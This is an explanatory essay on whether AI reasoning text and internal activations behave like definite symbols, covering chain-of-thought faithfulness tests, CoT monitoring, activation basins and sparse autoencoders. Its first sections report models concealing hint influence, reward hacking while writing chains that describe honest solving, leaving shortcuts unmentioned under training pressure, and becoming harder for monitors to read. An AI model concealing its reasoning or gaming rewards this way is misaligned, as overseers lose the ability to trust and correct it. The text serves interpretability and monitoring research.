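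In the standard test of faithfulness, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C when given the hint, the hint very probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the model acknowledges this in its chain of thought. Anthropic ran a well-known version in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. The unfaithful chains were also longer than the faithful ones, so a more detailed chain isn't necessarily more reliable.

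Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using the same six kinds of hint and 498 questions. The models acknowledged the hints at rates ranging from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Across the models, the rate was 53.9 percent for hints that appealed to the user's opinion and 35.5 percent for what the study calls consistency hints. Young also cites Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones.

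These percentages are inexact because somebody has to decide whether a sentence such as "the user suggests C, which seems plausible" admits an influence or only mentions the hint. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints about the user's opinion, some of the methods agreed barely more often than chance would predict. Still, no plausible way of counting would bring the low rates close to the near-perfect reliability we expect of a digital token.

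Which text the auditor sees also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the reasoning of 12 such models with the answers they gave users, in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the result. Only the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 55.4 percent of cases, only the answer did in 0.5 percent, and neither did in 11.8 percent. Someone who reads only the answers would therefore miss most of the acknowledgements. Outsiders can't do much better with some commercial models, because they don't see the full reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models give users summaries of the reasoning instead of the original text.

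### When a model needs the written steps

Hint tests usually involve questions that a model can answer without writing anything down. The model may settle on an answer internally and then write a justification, so the written steps have little to do with the result. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that this explains the failures, and that models struggle to evade a monitor when a task requires written reasoning. Even an incomplete chain can then be informative, because the model has to write down what it needs.

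A task in which every step has one right answer provides good evidence for part of this. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) gave 25 models four boxes holding the letters A to D and a list of swaps to carry out. The models wrote down the contents of all the boxes after each swap. Xin then replaced one of these written states with a different arrangement and let the model continue. For example, if the boxes hold B, A, C, D and the next step is to swap boxes 2 and 3, the right result is B, C, A, D. But if Xin changes the written state to D, A, C, B, a model that relies on what is written will continue with D, C, A, B.

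The largest Qwen3 model that Xin tested, with 14 billion parameters, followed the altered state to the end in 97 percent of cases in its base version and nearly 100 percent after further training. The smallest, with 0.6 billion, did so in only 16 to 18 percent, mostly because it couldn't do the task reliably in the first place. The models almost never went back and repaired the altered step. When they had to answer without writing any steps, the models that could do the task did no better than chance on problems with four or more swaps. (Chance is one in 24, since four letters have 24 possible arrangements.)

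In the larger models, the written states come close to being Haugeland symbols for the model as well as for its readers. They come in 24 definite types, and the model handles each one according to the arrangement it shows. Changing the arrangement has the effect one would expect from its ordinary meaning. No hint study shows anything similar for a phrase like "so the answer is B".

Xin acknowledges that the result has limits. It concerns one artificial task and fairly small models, which ran with their reasoning mode switched off. A model that follows an altered step may still have done other computation in parallel. How much a model needs to write also depends on what it can do internally. On problems with two swaps, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave the right answer without written steps 58 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the smallest model. A more capable model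 may be able to do four or even ten swaps internally, and its answer could then no longer depend on the states it writes.

A model can also depend on written reasoning that leaves out something important. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to choose among ten diagnoses for thyroid patients, each described by up to 22 attributes such as age, sex and laboratory values. They kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1 percent chance of giving the right diagnosis without written reasoning, so it couldn't have settled on the answer first and justified it afterwards.

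To measure an attribute's influence, they removed the sentence that mentioned it and sampled a thousand or more chains of thought with and without that sentence. Let p₁ be the share of correct diagnoses with the attribute and p₀ the share without it. If p₁ is larger, the attribute must have contributed to at least (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ of the correct answers. For instance, if the model is right 50 percent of the time when the patient's sex is mentioned and 40 percent when it isn't, the patient's sex must have contributed to at least a fifth of the correct answers.

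By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent of the correct diagnoses, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24 percent. The chains of thought almost never gave either one as a reason. Models often begin by copying out all the patient's details, so the chains could mention both, but a separate model judged that the reasoning did not use them.

To find out where the influence came in, the team took chains written without the attribute and added it to the prompt at the point where the model's answer had settled. They kept the reasoning up to that point and its activations fixed. This produced only about 7 percent of the total effect for sex and 14 percent for the thyroxine entry, so most of the influence must have come in earlier, while the model was writing. The attribute changed the course of the reasoning, although no sentence in it gave the attribute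 as a reason.

The box task and the diagnoses differ in what the monitor is looking for. A model that has to keep track of four boxes writes down their contents, which are what a reader wants to know. A model that diagnoses a patient may need to write down how the laboratory values compare, while the patient's sex pushes it towards one conclusion at several points without the model ever needing to write about it. Bürger and colleagues suggest that an influence will become visible if the model has to spend enough consecutive steps mainly on processing it. This is still a hypothesis, and their experiments used harmless tasks and models of at most 31 billion parameters. But it is a more careful version of the reply from necessity, because it requires that the model need to write about the particular thing the monitor is looking for.

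### How training changes what the words indicate

Even where written reasoning is informative, further training can make it less so. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's estimates, from its safety report on the Gemini 4 Argon model, of what happens when training puts pressure directly on a model's written reasoning. Google analysed shortcuts, meaning ways of getting a good score without properly doing the task, in an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of the run, talk of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61 percent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, talk of shortcuts hardly changed, so the pressure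 on the reasoning was probably the cause.

The words kept their ordinary meanings, and if the model wrote that it was going to take a shortcut, the sentence still meant that. But an auditor also relies on the absence of such sentences, and that absence became much weaker evidence of honest work. So an interpretation of each sentence can stay correct while the text becomes a worse guide to what the model is doing.

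*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes another experiment, in which models learned to cheat on programming tasks during training. When the training included a common penalty that keeps a model close to its starting version, the models still cheated, but their chains of thought described actually solving the problem. Reading those sentences in the ordinary way, as reports, gives the wrong account of what the models did.

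A model might also drift away from ordinary language. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post about the OpenAI model, relays an observation by the benchmarking organisation ARC Prize that the model wrote compact symbolic notes to keep track of its plans and of a game's rules and state. The post rightly adds that shorthand can be precise. Such notes could meet all of Haugeland's conditions, but as with the cipher machine, a reader who could easily tell the marks apart would still need the right table. Familiar words used in unfamiliar senses would be harder to deal with, because a reader would have no reason to look for a table. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company has seen no evidence that GPT-6 Astra conceals reasoning inside ordinary, seemingly unrelated text.

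OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful to monitors than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought (CoT) and had more control over what it wrote there. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, and OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. But *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

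How much of a model's reasoning appears in text depends partly on its design. Fortune (2026) reported that part of GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, in which activations pass through some of the same layers repeatedly, and that some of the model's reasoning steps therefore never appear as text. Safety researchers were alarmed. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* recounts Pachocki's reply that the number of steps the model can take in sequence without writing anything is not substantially larger than it was for GPT-4. If so, the change is smaller than it first seemed, but GPT-4 already did a great deal of computation between one text token and the next, all of it in activations.

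## Whether distributed activations come in definite types

Text tokens belong to definite types because a fixed list defines them. No such list exists for the activation vectors a network computes between one text token and the next. Haugeland's first condition requires the network itself to be able to distinguish kinds of activation vectors without borderline cases, as players can with poker chips but not with sand.

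Port and van Gelder (1991), in *Representing Aspects of Language*, applied this test to the neural networks of the time. They point out that a classical program can always determine whether a stored symbol is "foo", and that no symbol is ever somewhat "foo". They also ask whether a scheme has other tokens between any two of its tokens. Written English has none between "cat" and "cot", whereas the sounds of speech vary continuously.

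Neural networks seem unlikely to meet the requirement of definite types because their representations are distributed. Each representation is a pattern of activation over many units, and each unit also contributes to other representations. But only part of this description makes the requirement hard to meet.

### Patterns over many units

ASCII, a common code for storing letters, gives each letter a pattern of seven bits. A is 1000001 and B is 1000010. No single bit stands for A, and the first bit is 1 in every letter. An ASCII letter is still a perfect token, for the same reasons that binary codes for numbers are.

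A network could use the same kind of code. In an example from an essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series on interpretability, four neurons can represent a whole set of coloured shapes, just as four bits can represent sixteen numbers.

LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, a textbook chapter, summarises the philosopher Timothy van Gelder's analysis of the term "distributed". In one common sense, a representation is distributed if it is merely extended, using many units for each item. Being extended makes a network's representations robust, since losing one unit doesn't wipe out any item, but it doesn't distinguish networks from older kinds of system. For example, psychologists who believe in mental images think the images extend over whole areas of the cortex, but it would be odd to call them distributed for that reason.

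A problem arises when the same units carry two items at once. Suppose a device stores two letters in one set of seven bits by switching on every bit that is on in either letter's code. A and B together then give 1000011, which is the code for C. ASCII text avoids this by giving each letter its own seven bits. A transformer has a separate running vector for each text token, but that vector must carry everything the network represents at that position. At "Bridge", this might include the landmark, the city, the grammar of the sentence and the language of the passage.

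### Several contents at once

Van Gelder defined distributed representation by this sharing. In his doctoral thesis, *Distributed Representation* (1989), he called superposition the essence of distribution, meaning that one point in the space of possible representations stands for many contents at once. He concluded that distributed schemes are incompatible with both symbols and images as cognitive science usually defines them. Interpretability researchers use "superposition" more narrowly, to mean storing more features than a space has dimensions.

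The conclusion is too strong if the sharing happens only in a network's weights, the constants it learns in training. Van Gelder counted this as superposition too. A Hopfield network, a classic model of memory, stores all its memories in one set of weights, but when it recalls something, its activations settle into the pattern for a single memory, so the recalled patterns can be of definite types. Recall becomes unreliable if the number of memories exceeds about a fifth of the number of units. Van Gelder also accepted that superposition comes in degrees, since a system may use some of its resources for many contents and others for few.

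When items are stored in shared activations, whether they fall into definite types can depend on how many are stored. Port and van Gelder give the example of a recursive auto-associative memory, a network that compresses a whole sequence into one pattern of fixed size and can later unpack it. As the number of sequences grows, their patterns get so close together that the network can no longer decode them reliably and starts to confuse different sequences. They call such a system essentially analog. With only a few sequences, whose patterns are well separated, the same design could pass Haugeland's test.

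Haugeland's essay "Representational Genera" (1991) approaches distributed representation by first distinguishing two broad kinds, or genera, of representation. Sentences, formulas and computer programs belong to the logical genus, while pictures, maps and scale models belong to the iconic one. Roth explains in *Haugeland on Representational Genera* that Haugeland thought the contents of sentences and pictures differ in structure, although people usually assume that the two can have the same content in different forms. The sentence "The Earth is round" picks out an object and a property. A silhouette of the Earth against a bright background only shows how light and dark vary from some viewpoint. If the Earth were transparent, the sentence could still be true but the silhouette would be wrong.

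Haugeland then considered whether distributed representation is a third genus. On his approach, the answer depends on the structure of what such representations represent, not on how many units represent each item. Van Gelder later acknowledged in *Distributed vs. local representation* that it may be a mistake to define distribution by how items correspond to the units that represent them, and he cited Haugeland's essay for an alternative.

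Definite types therefore wouldn't be enough to make activations language-like. A digital photograph consists of perfect tokens, yet it represents a pattern of light. Haugeland also argued that turning a picture into a description takes wits, because one has to supply facts about objects that the picture doesn't contain. If activations belong to a genus of their own, a researcher who labels one "Golden Gate Bridge" may likewise be adding something to its content. One reader of Roth's post suggests a continuum instead of a sharp division. It runs from scale models through photographs and the London Underground map to sentences, with fewer of the object's properties shown at each stage.

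### Three features in two dimensions

A small example shows when overlapping features can still be definite. Suppose a network represents three features with only two numbers, by giving them directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees in a plane. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so a vector of length 1 along the first direction gives a reading of 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for each of the others. When several features are active, their vectors add up, and so do the readings. Suppose a later layer counts a feature as present if its reading is above 0.25.

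| Active features | First reading | Second reading | Third reading | Noise margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| First | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| First and second | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | Wrong without any noise |

The noise margin is the smallest change in a reading that could cause a mistake. It is 0.75 when one feature is active and 0.25 when two are. When all three are active, their vectors cancel and leave the same zero vector as when none is, so no threshold can distinguish the two cases.

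The three features can therefore have definite types as long as at most two are active together. More generally, features in superposition can have definite types only if activity is sparse, meaning that only a few of the possible features are active at a time.

The example also assumes that an active feature always has strength 1. If the first feature has strength 1 and the second has strength 0.4, the readings are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7, and the layer fails to detect the second feature. Varying strengths also remove the gaps between types. With all strengths at 1, the possible vectors are seven points, the corners and centre of a hexagon. If strengths can take any positive value, the possible vectors fill the whole plane, and no gap separates a very weak feature from an absent one. Sparse activity can't fix this, so the network must also be insensitive to differences in strength, or at least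 keep them away from the threshold.

Real networks have thousands of dimensions, so their directions can overlap much less. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, restate the usual superposition hypothesis with an explicit limit: any two feature directions overlap by at most some small number δ. Suppose that k features are active at strength 1. In the worst case, the others reduce the reading of an active feature to 1 − (k − 1)δ, while an absent feature reads kδ. Some threshold is sure to separate them if the first number is larger than the second, which means that

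(2k − 1)δ < 1

With overlaps of up to 0.05, this guarantees correct readings for up to ten active features. In practice, readings could probably stay correct with more, because overlaps with opposite signs partly cancel.

### Regions where small changes have little effect

Whether real networks keep their activations apart in this way is an empirical question. Istvan Berkeley and colleagues found early signs of it in small networks in the 1990s. They plotted how strongly each hidden unit (a unit between input and output) responded to each input to the network. In networks whose units could respond less as their input increased, the activations often fell into separate bands, some of which had a simple description. Berkeley later argued that such bands are symbols as well as parts of a distributed code.

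Critics examined one of the same networks and disagreed. Many bands helped explain the network's response only in combination with bands in other units. A researcher could also interpret a band quite differently from how the network's own output units used it. Gaps between activations therefore establish definite types only if later parts of the network also treat each band as one type.

Researchers can test whether a language model's activations come in definite types by changing them in small steps. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) used two prompts that differ only in their last word, "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". They replaced the activation vector after the first layer with a mixture of the two prompts' vectors, moving from one to the other in 50 steps.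 In a small Qwen2 model, the output hardly changed at first, then changed abruptly, then hardly changed again. The two vectors seemed to lie in separate stable regions with a sharp boundary between them.

Untrained models had no such regions. The boundaries sharpened with training and were sharper in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 7 billion parameters. The regions were also much bigger than the network's smallest computational divisions, since hundreds or thousands of its internal gates switched sign between one prompt and the other.

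These regions are promising candidates for types, but they differ from the tokens of a digital system. Janiak and colleagues took two similar prompts, ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", and found that the output changed steadily as they moved from one prompt's vector to the other's. They concluded that the two vectors probably belong to one region. If so, differences within a region still affect the output, whereas a computer treats 0.95 and 1.05 on a hard disk as exactly the same. In the larger Qwen2 models, the results for similar and dissimilar prompts were also more alike, perhaps because these models make finer distinctions. Either the larger models have more types, or the original regions were never types.

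In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (October 2026) drew a circle through two activation vectors from ordinary text, ran the points on it through several layers and measured how far neighbouring points moved apart. The layers stretched the space between the two vectors more than the space close to either one, so each vector lay in its own basin, with a barrier between them. Artificial vectors with similar overall statistics mostly shared a basin. Barrier height alone distinguished natural pairs from artificial ones with scores of 0.938 to 0.996, depending on the model, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

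Artificial vectors also came to behave more like natural ones as they passed through more layers. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction spread over the whole network. If they are right, the layers act somewhat like computer circuits, which push voltages away from the middle range.

The basins also matter for behaviour. Pushing the activation at a single position into a "refusal" basin was enough to make Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse to answer why the sky is blue. In another experiment, the team used a direction that makes a model switch from English to Chinese, and pushed each activation to the bottom of the neighbouring basin. On a new collection of texts, 77.9 percent of tokens were Chinese with this method, compared with 74.8 percent when every activation was pushed by the best single distance. The improvement is modest, but one would not expect any if the basins had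 no part in the computation.

Still, the number of types is unclear. An activation lies in a basin for refusal or compliance along one direction, and in a basin for English, Chinese or Greek along others. Two random activations in the same language usually have a barrier between them too, so the basins may form types at several levels of detail. Activations within a basin also remain distinct, because the layers only stretch the basin less than its surroundings. Finlayson and colleagues expect very similar activations, such as those for one word in slightly different contexts, to be more complicated and perhaps form a continuous surface.

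If the layers removed every small disturbance, they would also remove weak features. Theories of how networks compute in superposition therefore predict that the layers resist changes in arbitrary directions more than changes along feature directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this prediction in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026). They note that the evidence for superposition in language models is still indirect and comes mainly from the success of sparse autoencoders.

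They took pairs of directions that probably represent features, such as wealth and gender, and pushed activations along each direction and along mixtures of the two until the state near the end of the network had changed by a set amount. Let x and y be the parts of a push along the two directions, each divided by the push that the direction needs on its own. They found that the pushes that are just large enough fit the formula

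xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

If p is 2, only the total size of the push matters, and the network treats these two directions the same as their mixtures. If p is larger, a mixture has to go further than a push along either direction alone. For wealth and gender in Gemma-2-9B, p was 2.40. Across six models, p averaged about 2.3 for directions of this kind, compared with about 2 for random directions.

The formula also shows that these features are far from being separate switches. An equal mixture of two directions has to go 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as far as a push along one direction, which is about 6 percent farther when p is 2.40. If each feature had its own threshold and ignored the other completely, p would be infinite and the mixture would have to go 41 percent farther. The models favour the candidate directions, but only slightly. The result also extends the evidence for stable regions to Gemma, a family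 of models that Janiak and colleagues had named as an exception.

### Seven days or one circle

The features discussed so far are single directions. Engels and colleagues looked for features that need two or more dimensions and don't split into simpler ones. A feature splits if its parts vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or are never active together, as with separate directions for different breeds of dog. Using learned dictionaries, they found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as a circle in calendar order, and the months as another. Neither of a circle's two coordinates identifies a day or month by itself.

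Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to answer questions like which day comes two days after Monday. A circle might hold seven definite types, or it might work like the dial of a clock, with a meaning at every point. Engels and colleagues reported evidence that it works like a dial, because phrases for early and late times of day moved the activation towards the day before or the day after, as if the circle represented time continuously.

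Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, came to the opposite conclusion two years later. They averaged the activations for each day, drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages and moved activations along it at constant speed. At layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, this changed the model's behaviour little near each day and quickly in between. At layer 28, close to the output, the change was smoother. An earlier experiment by another team had found smooth changes, but it had intervened at this late stage, where few layers remain to process the altered activation as one day or another.

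Gupta and colleagues then checked whether the space between two days represents the time of day. Clock times moved the activation around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", moved it about as much. They also gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation for the day halfway towards the next or previous day. This changed the model's predicted time by about a minute. An equally large push in a direction outside the circle, which represented early and late, changed it by one to two hours.

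In ordinary web text, the seven types are less obvious. Within the plane of the circle, activations for the same day typically scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart, so someone looking only at this plane would often mistake one day for another. But much of the scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together. To remove this shift, the team replaced the day in each passage with each of the other six and subtracted the average activation. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, and the activations formed seven clear clusters.

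The days are therefore definite types relative to their context. A researcher can measure the shift by running every passage seven times, but the network has to handle it in a single run, and the experiment doesn't show how. Part of the staircase also arises because the names of the days are separate text tokens. When Gupta and colleagues excluded these names from the output, the pattern weakened but didn't disappear. The result also concerns a concept with exactly seven values, so it may not hold for concepts that vary continuously.

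### Quantities that vary smoothly

Some things that a network represents have no natural division into types. For example, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a model that tracks how many characters a line of text contains. The activations for different counts lie along a single smooth curve in activation space, which the paper calls a manifold. A learned dictionary divided the curve into ten features, each active over part of the range, with two active at a time for most counts. Interpolating between neighbouring features reproduced 150 positions on the curve quite accurately. A researcher who treated these features as ten types and ignored how strongly each was active would lose most of the information about the count.

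*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) gives another case, in which a model estimates the mean of a distribution. It reports that the model's numerical estimates lie on curved surfaces and that the direction a probe needs to read the mean rotates as the mean changes. No fixed direction works well over the whole range, so neither the strength of one feature nor the presence of one type captures the estimate.

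Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, tried to recover the positions of celestial objects from the activations of models with around 100 billion parameters. They succeeded in most of the models, with typical errors of 12 to 21 degrees at best, or one to two fists held at arm's length. The positions lay on a sphere in activation space, and the researchers ruled out that they were merely reading a flat map. A sphere has no gaps where one type could end and another begin. But recovering the positions doesn't show that every point on the sphere is meaningful to the models. The weekday circle also looked continuous until Gupta and colleagues intervened on it.

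There is some evidence of this kind for colours and temperatures. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers moved activations along such curves while a model named colours from their numerical codes or described temperatures in words. The outputs changed smoothly and predictably. Smooth outputs alone are not conclusive, since the weekday experiments also produced them at a late layer. But colours and temperatures have intermediate values, which makes a continuous representation more plausible for them than for days. Gupta and colleagues leave the corresponding test on colours to future work.

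Models can also respond sensibly to states between two words. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) reports that a model given an embedding partway between "cats" and "dogs" treated it as an animal, and whether it said the animal meowed depended on where the embedding lay between the two. Models asked to repeat an embedding between "apples" and "bananas" did not produce a third word. Mixtures of logical operations such as AND and OR behaved like fuzzy operations, with truth values between true and false. These experiments show that a network has no general mechanism that forces every input into one of its familiar types. In peg solitaire, by contrast, a peg halfway into a hole isn't a position. The experiments can't show that networks rely on intermediate states, because such embeddings never occur in normal use.

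The evidence supports definite types for some contents but not others. Days of the week come closest to having definite types, and refusal and choice of language also show separate basins. Character counts vary smoothly, and colours and temperatures probably do too. A single activation vector may well carry both kinds of content at once. An interpretability method that returns only on-or-off units would then represent the day accurately but misrepresent the number of characters.

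### Types with numbers attached

Some representations seem to combine a definite type with a quantity. Gupta and colleagues gave models sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and varied how likely the sentence made each day. Activations stayed near the line from the centre of the circle through one of the days, and moved inwards as the sentence became less certain. If points between the days represented uncertainty, an even split should have put the activation halfway between them. When the two days were equally likely, activations were instead 21 to 27 percent closer to the centre than when the sentence was certain about one day. The angle indicates which day, and the distance from the centre indicates how certain the sentence is about it.

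Haugeland's definition excludes such a unit if the later layers use the distance, but the experiment doesn't establish that they do. In a formal system, a faint "Monday" would have to count exactly as much as a strong one. Paul Rosenbloom's hybrid symbols, from *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis*, would fit better. Rosenbloom reduces a symbol to an atom, which has no smaller atoms as parts and is distinct from every other atom. A hybrid symbol is an atom with attached numbers that influence how the system processes it. The atom need not stand for anything.

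This keeps the definite types but drops the rule that only type and position count. It also drops the requirement that every symbol has a meaning under an interpretation of the whole system. In return, the definition covers probabilities and activations, which have been central to much of AI's recent success.

When Rosenbloom applies the definition to neural networks, however, a node's type is just its place in the network. In his example, a small network receives a word as six activations, one for each input node. The third node can't be mistaken for the fourth, so the condition of definite type holds automatically, whatever the activations are. The types carry no information about which word the network received, because all of that information is in the activations' numerical values.

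Hybrid symbols are more useful as a description of the weekdays, where experiments support both the seven types and the quantity attached to them. But reading such a unit requires knowing what both its type and its number mean. The number seems to represent confidence for the weekdays, but its meaning is still unsettled for the Golden Gate Bridge feature. An alarm based on a hybrid symbol would also have borderline cases, where activations are close to its threshold.

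## Whether sparse autoencoders find one vocabulary of units

Gupta and colleagues could test the days of the week for definite types because they knew beforehand that there were seven to look for. For most of what a network represents, researchers have no such list. They usually make one with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns a numbered dictionary of directions from the activations alone. The entries might be the words of a settled vocabulary if the network has one, but an SAE returns a dictionary either way. Researchers have therefore changed the dictionary's size and repeated the training to see whether the same entries reappear.

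### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE turns each activation vector x into a long list of strengths f, almost all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from that list. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the two steps in a form equivalent to this:

f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The first line is the encoder. Each row of the matrix E takes a reading of x, like the reading of 2.8 in the toy bridge example, and b shifts the readings up or down. The non-linearity σ then sets negative readings to zero, and in some designs small ones too. The second line is the decoder. Each column of D is a direction, and the decoder multiplies each direction by its strength, then adds the results and a constant vector c. Each latent has one row of E, which determines when it is active, and one column of D, which determines what it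 adds to the rebuilt vector x̂.

An SAE can encode the earlier toy vector (2, 1, 2) with a dictionary of four directions: (0.6, 0, 0.8), (0, 1, 0), (−0.8, 0, 0.6) and (0.8, 0, −0.6). If the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, with no shifts, the readings are 2.8, 1, −0.4 and 0.4, and the non-linearity sets −0.4 to zero. If the SAE may use only two latents at a time, it keeps the 2.8 and the 1 and rebuilds the vector as (1.68, 1, 2.24), with a squared error of 0.16.

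Training starts from random matrices and adjusts them, usually over hundreds of millions of activation vectors or more, to reduce the loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. S(f) penalises lists with too much activity, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. In the oldest design, S(f) is the ℓ1 penalty, the sum of the strengths. A TopK SAE has no such penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths for each vector. BatchTopK applies the same limit on average over a batch of vectors, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. None of these losses depends on what the network does with x afterwards.

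SAE latents look a lot like token types because there is a finite list of them, none is halfway between number 6510 and number 6511, and each is either active or at zero. But the researcher sets the length of the list before training, and the latents are distinct only because they have different numbers, like the nodes in Rosenbloom's account of neural networks. An active latent's strength also varies continuously. On Haugeland's account, two activations belong to one type if the rest of the network treats them alike, but the SAE has no access to the rest of the network.

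Researchers had hoped to find what Leask and colleagues call canonical units, a unique and complete set of units that don't divide into smaller ones. Requiring uniqueness is slightly unfair, since even peg solitaire has either one type of token or 33, depending on the description. Those two descriptions are harmless because each can be translated into the other without loss. Different dictionaries for one network would be just as harmless if they could be translated in the same way.

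### Six parts or nine combinations

When researchers enlarge a dictionary, one latent often splits into several. Leask and colleagues mention a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split in a larger dictionary into three latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found separate latents for words that begin with a lowercase and an uppercase L. Such splitting is compatible with definite types, because a larger dictionary may simply list finer kinds, just as English has both "dog" and "terrier".

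A larger dictionary may also have latents for combinations of features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes with six directions. A dictionary with six latents can store each colour and shape separately, so a blue square activates two latents. A dictionary with nine latents can store every combination, so a blue square activates only one. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well, but training favours the second because it is sparser. The second also has a lower ℓ1 penalty. If the directions for blue and square are perpendicular and each has strength 1, the ℓ1 norm is 2 with separate latents and √2 (about 1.41) with a single latent for the combination. *Tree SAE* (2026), which gives the example of a "red triangle" latent, treats this as a reason to build hierarchy into the dictionary.

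In the dictionary of nine, "blue square" and "blue circle" are separate entries. Someone who compared their directions would find a cosine of 0.5 and might infer that they share a part, but the list of active latents doesn't show this.

Leask and colleagues looked for such hidden parts by training a second SAE on the directions in another SAE's dictionary. The first dictionary had 49,152 latents for GPT-2. The second had 2,304 entries and used about four of them for each latent in the first. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time.

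These parts are an incomplete description, because the second SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions. The rest of the Einstein direction may be specific to Einstein. The latent divides into recognisable parts, but the network may still use its direction as a single unit.

The dictionaries of six and nine translate into each other perfectly if every input has exactly one colour and one shape, but real dictionaries of different sizes don't. Leask and colleagues inserted latents from a 1,536-latent dictionary for GPT-2 into a 768-latent one, one at a time. If a latent only repeats what the smaller dictionary already captures, inserting it makes the reconstruction worse. Many latents improved the reconstruction, so they added information the smaller dictionary had missed. One such latent responded to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller dictionary's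 error was higher than usual by 0.589 and the larger one's by 0.293.

Leask and colleagues concluded that no single dictionary size gives a complete set of indivisible units, although they did not test very large dictionaries. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, explain why size matters even if the network does have a definite number of concepts. A dictionary with too few latents must leave out or merge concepts, while one with too many must contain latents that are never active or that duplicate one another. Nobody knows the right number, so a researcher can't infer the size of the network's vocabulary from the size of the dictionary.

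### A latent that skips "short"

Absorption is harder to reconcile with definite types. Chanin and colleagues studied a public dictionary for layer 3 of Google's Gemma-2-2B in which latent 6510 seems to stand for "starts with S". It is active on most words that start with S, but not on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to "short" and its variants, is active instead.

The model still represents that "short" starts with S. Latent 1085 contains about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510, but it activates about five times as strongly on "short", so it contributes a similar amount. Switching off latent 1085 made the model worse at naming the first letter of "short". After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

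Sparsity also causes absorption. "Short" always starts with S, so an SAE can represent both facts with one active latent instead of two. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a toy model with four features in a 50-dimensional space. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly. When feature 1 occurred only together with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 switched off whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 represented both. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this situation, and they found it in every SAE they tested on a language model, including hundreds of public ones. Wider and sparser SAEs had more absorption.

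*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, points out that if two features always occurred together, training on reconstruction alone could never reliably separate them.

"Starts with S" may well be a definite type in the network, since the same direction represents it for "short" and for other words, and affects spelling in both cases. Latent 6510 represents "starts with S" with an unstated list of exceptions, so it is not that type. An auditor who relied on the latent would miss the exceptions without any warning.

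### Training the same dictionary twice

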